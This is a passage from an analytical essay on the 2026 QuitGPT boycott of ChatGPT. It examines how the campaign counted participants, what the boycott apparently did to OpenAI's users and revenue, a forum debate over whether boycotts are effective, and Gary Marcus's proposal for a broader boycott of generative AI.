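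Hours later, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. He said it contained the same limits that Anthropic had demanded (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). But in a statement, QuitGPT accused him of taking a "corrupt deal" that allowed "killer robots and mass surveillance" (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). OpenAI soon amended the agreement and said it now prohibited domestic surveillance, but sceptics thought the wording was vague enough to permit some (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #69*).

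Claude overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app chart on 28 February, as Axios reported in *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). In the following week, more than a million people a day signed up for Claude, according to Anthropic figures reported by Fortune (2026).

The Pentagon dispute may not explain all of Claude's climb in the rankings. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Claude was 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT, and in the top 10 from then on. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives the dispute a larger role. In its data, from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower, Claude rose more than 20 places between 22 February and the end of the month. Either way, new customers were rewarding Anthropic for its stand on weapons in the same month that it dropped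 its pledge to pause.

### What the counter counted

QuitGPT's published total grew from 17,000 to more than four million, but the definition changed. The 17,000 reported in TechRadar had signed a pledge saying that they had cancelled or would cancel. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) said the next figure also counted people pledging to cancel. But a footnote in an unofficial copy of QuitGPT's site from mid-February defined the total as people who had "shared on social media or joined on quitgpt.org".

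Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reported that the organisers said tens of thousands of people had signed up to quit their subscriptions, while the site claimed 700,000 participants. If "tens of thousands" means fewer than 100,000, at least six in seven participants had done something else, such as sharing a post.

The definitions were even looser for the later totals in FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), The New Arab's *AI, ethics, and global conflict* (2026) and Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

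| Date in 2026 | Total | What the source says it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | 17,000 | People who pledged that they had cancelled or would |
| February | 700,000 | Pledges to cancel; by the site's footnote, also people who shared a post |
| 25 February | 1.2 million | Apparently anyone who ticked a box on the site |
| 2 March | 1.5 million | People who cancelled, shared a message or signed up |
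| Early March | 2.5 million | People who cancelled, pledged to stop or shared news of the boycott |
| 22 April | Over 4 million | People who signed the petition |
| 10 June | 4 million | Signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data" |

The total hardly moved between April and June, so most of the growth probably came in the first ten weeks or so.

Some writers nevertheless treated it as a count of cancellations. According to the introduction to *Raving Against the Machine*, the campaign got over four million people to cancel their subscriptions. A MediaPost columnist claimed to be one of 1.5 million people who had cancelled. But in the Psst.org interview, the organisers estimated that they had directly caused a little over 200,000 cancellations, a figure Psst.org said it hadn't verified.

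If all 1.2 million people on the counter in late February had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost 2.4% of its subscribers, who numbered about 50 million at the time. It would also have lost $288 million a year, or 1.4% of its annualised revenue for 2025. The true figure for late February must be lower, because many of those people had only shared a post or had never paid. The organisers' figure of 200,000 cancellations would be 0.4% of subscribers and $48 million a year, about 0.2% of revenue.

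The organisers also say that these cancellations cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. Nobody could have observed such a fall, since OpenAI's shares didn't trade on a stock exchange. The figure is $7,500 per cancellation, or 31 times a year's payments, so the organisers probably multiplied the lost revenue by the sort of ratio investors use to value AI companies. That is a reasonable guess, and Dickens's model includes a similar step. But $1.5 billion is only 0.2% of the $730 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in February.

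Organisers can also target institutions, which spend much more than any individual. According to the campaign, one person at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel its contract with OpenAI, worth over $1 million a year. If the university agreed, OpenAI would lose as much as if about 4,200 people cancelled Plus, and the signatories wouldn't have to give anything up individually.

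### Bregman's case on the EA Forum

When Laing relayed Rutger Bregman's LinkedIn post to the EA Forum on 25 February, he asked whether even a 5% chance of harming OpenAI or pushing it to reform might justify some effort or money. He thought Open Philanthropy probably couldn't help because of a conflict of interest over Anthropic, and he wasn't sure the campaign needed money. That doubt matters because a donor should care how much a gift raises the chance of success, and a campaign that already has millions of views for free may gain little from a few thousand dollars.

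Bregman had written that successful boycotts pick one target that is both symbolically powerful and vulnerable. Michael Dickens objected that Bregman gave only one example, the 1955 bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, and no evidence that it was an important cause of the end of segregation. Laing accepted the point and changed "strong case" to "decent case" in his title. Dickens had no firm view on whether Bregman was right, but said he wouldn't discourage anyone from boycotting ChatGPT, because "decreasing OpenAI's revenue is good for the world".

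The effect of the Montgomery boycott is hard to separate from that of a lawsuit that ran alongside it. The boycott ended after the US Supreme Court upheld a ruling in that lawsuit against segregated seating on the city's buses. Another commenter, ElliotTep, pointed to a forum post arguing that historical social movements can be used to justify almost anything.

Laing replied that activists know from experience that picking one specific thing to win often works. David Manheim doubted that this counted as evidence. He said the incentives in activism could make the belief well established whether or not it was true. Laing thought this was too cynical, since many activists badly want to win. He described a campaign his wife had led in the Gulu district of northern Uganda, where shops sold spirits in plastic sachets for about 15 cents. Over three years, a small church group built a coalition of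 churches, mosques, charities and local government, and got the district to ban the sachets. The cheapest alcohol on sale now costs twice as much. No other district had done this, so it is hard to believe the ban would have happened without the campaign.

Manheim answered that he wasn't accusing anyone of malice. He wrote that a belief can take hold even if only a minority have an incentive to hold it, and that it is then about as hard to refute as it would have been to establish. The Gulu campaign is good evidence that a narrow aim can succeed. But its organisers won by getting a law passed, and nobody had to persuade drinkers to stop buying sachets, so it is better evidence for lobbying for a specific rule than for a boycott.

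Commenters in the thread also argued about party politics. David_R was convinced by the case but put off that both Bregman's post and QuitGPT's website opened with Brockman's donation to MAGA Inc. He strongly dislikes the MAGA movement but thought the framing was more partisan than it needed to be. Another commenter, titotal, replied that people need some active motivation to keep up a boycott, and that dislike of Trump is a powerful and widespread one. In titotal's view, an appeal designed to offend nobody would be "wishy-washy" and wouldn't motivate people.

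titotal is probably right about recruiting boycotters. But some people worried about AI risk want laws that will need votes from both parties, and they could lose allies if the public comes to see distrust of AI companies as a Democratic cause. A reader of the Psst.org interview who isn't a fan of Trump complained that tying ChatGPT to him made the nonprofit look biased.

Hazem Hassan, who switched to Claude during the discussion in Laing's thread, wrote that Bregman's reasoning hadn't particularly convinced him. He thought he had switched because he was prompted to consider a boycott several times in a few days, which he admitted was "not very rational". His more considered reason was that moving $20 a month to Anthropic was unlikely to do harm, and he wondered why he had never thought of it before. A campaign can therefore change people's behaviour by raising the question repeatedly, even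 if its arguments don't convince them.

### When boycotts work

Bregman made a fuller case in a Guardian article that the Irish Examiner reprinted as *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*. He argued that the most effective boycotts are "narrow" and "easy", and added the campaigns against Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023 as examples. By contrast, calls to leave Facebook or Amazon failed because they asked people to give up too much.

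These extra examples only partly answer Dickens, because Bregman chose them because they fit and doesn't count the narrow, easy boycotts that failed. Montgomery also contradicts the "easy" half of his rule, since by his own account the city's Black residents walked or drove to work for 381 days.

The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of US companies that newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005, and found that companies gave in more readily when the boycott got a lot of press attention and when their reputation was already declining. He and Sarah Soule also examined share prices around the dates of protests against US companies between 1962 and 1990. Protests affected the share price more when they got more coverage, but less when the company had already been in the news a lot.

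By these standards, QuitGPT had press attention in its favour, and OpenAI's reputation had suffered several times. But few companies are in the news as much as OpenAI, so investors had probably heard most of the complaints before. King also studied only boycotts that a newspaper had covered, so his findings don't show how likely a small group is to get coverage.

*How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) describes another experiment, a 2018 study by Damon Centola and colleagues, on how many people a movement needs. The researchers put people into ten groups of about 20, let each group settle on a shared convention, and then added confederates who pushed for a different one. The whole group adopted the new convention when confederates made up a quarter of it, but nothing changed when they made up less. In one trial, a single extra confederate made the difference between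 the two outcomes.

A quarter of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users is 225 million people, and QuitGPT then claimed a total of 2.5 million. But Alberto points out that the experiment tested social norms in small groups, and that the threshold for abandoning a product may be lower. The players also earned money by matching one another, whereas a Claude user loses almost nothing if their friends use ChatGPT. The result may be more relevant to whether a few people could establish a norm against paying OpenAI within a small organisation.

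Switching chatbots is easy, which makes a boycott as easy to leave as to join. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 chatbot users, found that people routinely use two or three chatbots and choose between them by task. Fourteen respondents had made Claude their main chatbot, and 11 of those had come from ChatGPT. The numbers are small, but they suggest that many people who switch will still have ChatGPT available when they are dissatisfied with Claude.

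### ChatGPT's users and OpenAI's revenue afterwards

Lee reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on 28 February compared with the day before. The organisers put the rise at almost 600%. One-star reviews increased nearly ninefold that day, and new US downloads fell by 13%. Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% on 27 February and another 25% the next day.

Use of ChatGPT changed much less. Its daily users in the US fell 13% on the Saturday but were only 2% lower than a week earlier, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend dip. Visits to the website fell more, by 17% on the Sunday compared with a week earlier. Worldwide, the app's daily users rose 3% on Monday 2 March, and ChatGPT still had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude.

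These figures don't isolate the boycott's effect. People can delete an app without having paid for it, and deleting it doesn't cancel a subscription. Users also had other reasons to leave that month, including ads, complaints about GPT-5.2's writing and the retirement of GPT-4o, which many people loved. A QuitGPT spokesperson told The New Arab that it was "not possible to say exactly" whether the movement had played a part in the uninstalls.

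Bregman's main evidence that OpenAI was vulnerable also predates the campaign. He wrote that its market share had collapsed from 69% to 45% in a year. Kim (2026) traces those figures to the research firm Apptopia's estimates of ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market in January 2025 and January 2026. In a fast-growing market, a product can lose share while gaining users, as ChatGPT apparently did.

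If the press report of nearly $70 billion in September is right, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by about $50 billion in the nine months after the end of 2025, or about $183 million a day. This growth doesn't show that the boycott did nothing, because revenue would have looked almost the same if the boycott had worked. At that rate, the organisers' 200,000 cancellations would have delayed OpenAI's growth by about six hours, and even 1.2 million would have delayed it by less than two days.

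To measure the boycott's effect on revenue, we would need to know what OpenAI would have earned without it, and nobody does. Much of the growth may have come from businesses and programmers, whom the campaign hardly reached, which would hide a loss among ordinary subscribers. A better test would compare cancellations in places where the campaign was widely seen and similar places where it wasn't. OpenAI has the data for this, and analysts who buy payment records might be able to try it.

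The boycott may also have had effects that don't appear in revenue. OpenAI amended its Pentagon agreement within days, and the organisers say Altman told staff he had handled the deal badly. They credit pressure from employees as well as the public, and pressure from employees may well have mattered more.

### What the boycotters asked for

QuitGPT says it will stop only when it can verify that OpenAI has met its demands. It wants OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and the company to ban the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI could agree to all of this and still train its next model on schedule. QuitGPT would then call off the boycott, and people who fear extinction would lose their most popular argument against paying.

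Someone with that fear might still join, because cancelling takes a little money from OpenAI in the meantime and adds to the number journalists report. One of the campaign's targets is a $125 million political fund that, according to Bregman, attacks politicians who try to regulate AI. It would help them directly if the fund backed down.

OpenAI has given in to its users before, when they wanted something that was easy to grant. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after users protested. The protests began what *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) calls the Keep4o movement. But those users were asking for more of the product, and the concession lasted only around six months. OpenAI retired the model for good in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

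A boycott aimed at the danger itself would need much larger demands. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called for one on 9 September 2026 in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026). He worries about catastrophes such as engineered pathogens, wars that start from disinformation and attacks on infrastructure, though he doesn't expect AI to kill everyone. He thinks the companies have no serious plan to prevent such catastrophes, and wants them to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that people can't trust. He says the public could end the boycott once the companies "get their house in order".

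This fits the worries on the forums far better than QuitGPT's list does, and it mostly leaves party politics aside. But it fails both of Bregman's tests. It covers every company's generative AI, so customers can't join by switching to Claude, and they have to give up tools that programmers in METR's trial wouldn't go without even for paid research. Marcus doesn't say who would judge whether the companies had done enough. He would prefer government action, including a deal with China, and calls a boycott "a last but possibly necessary resort".
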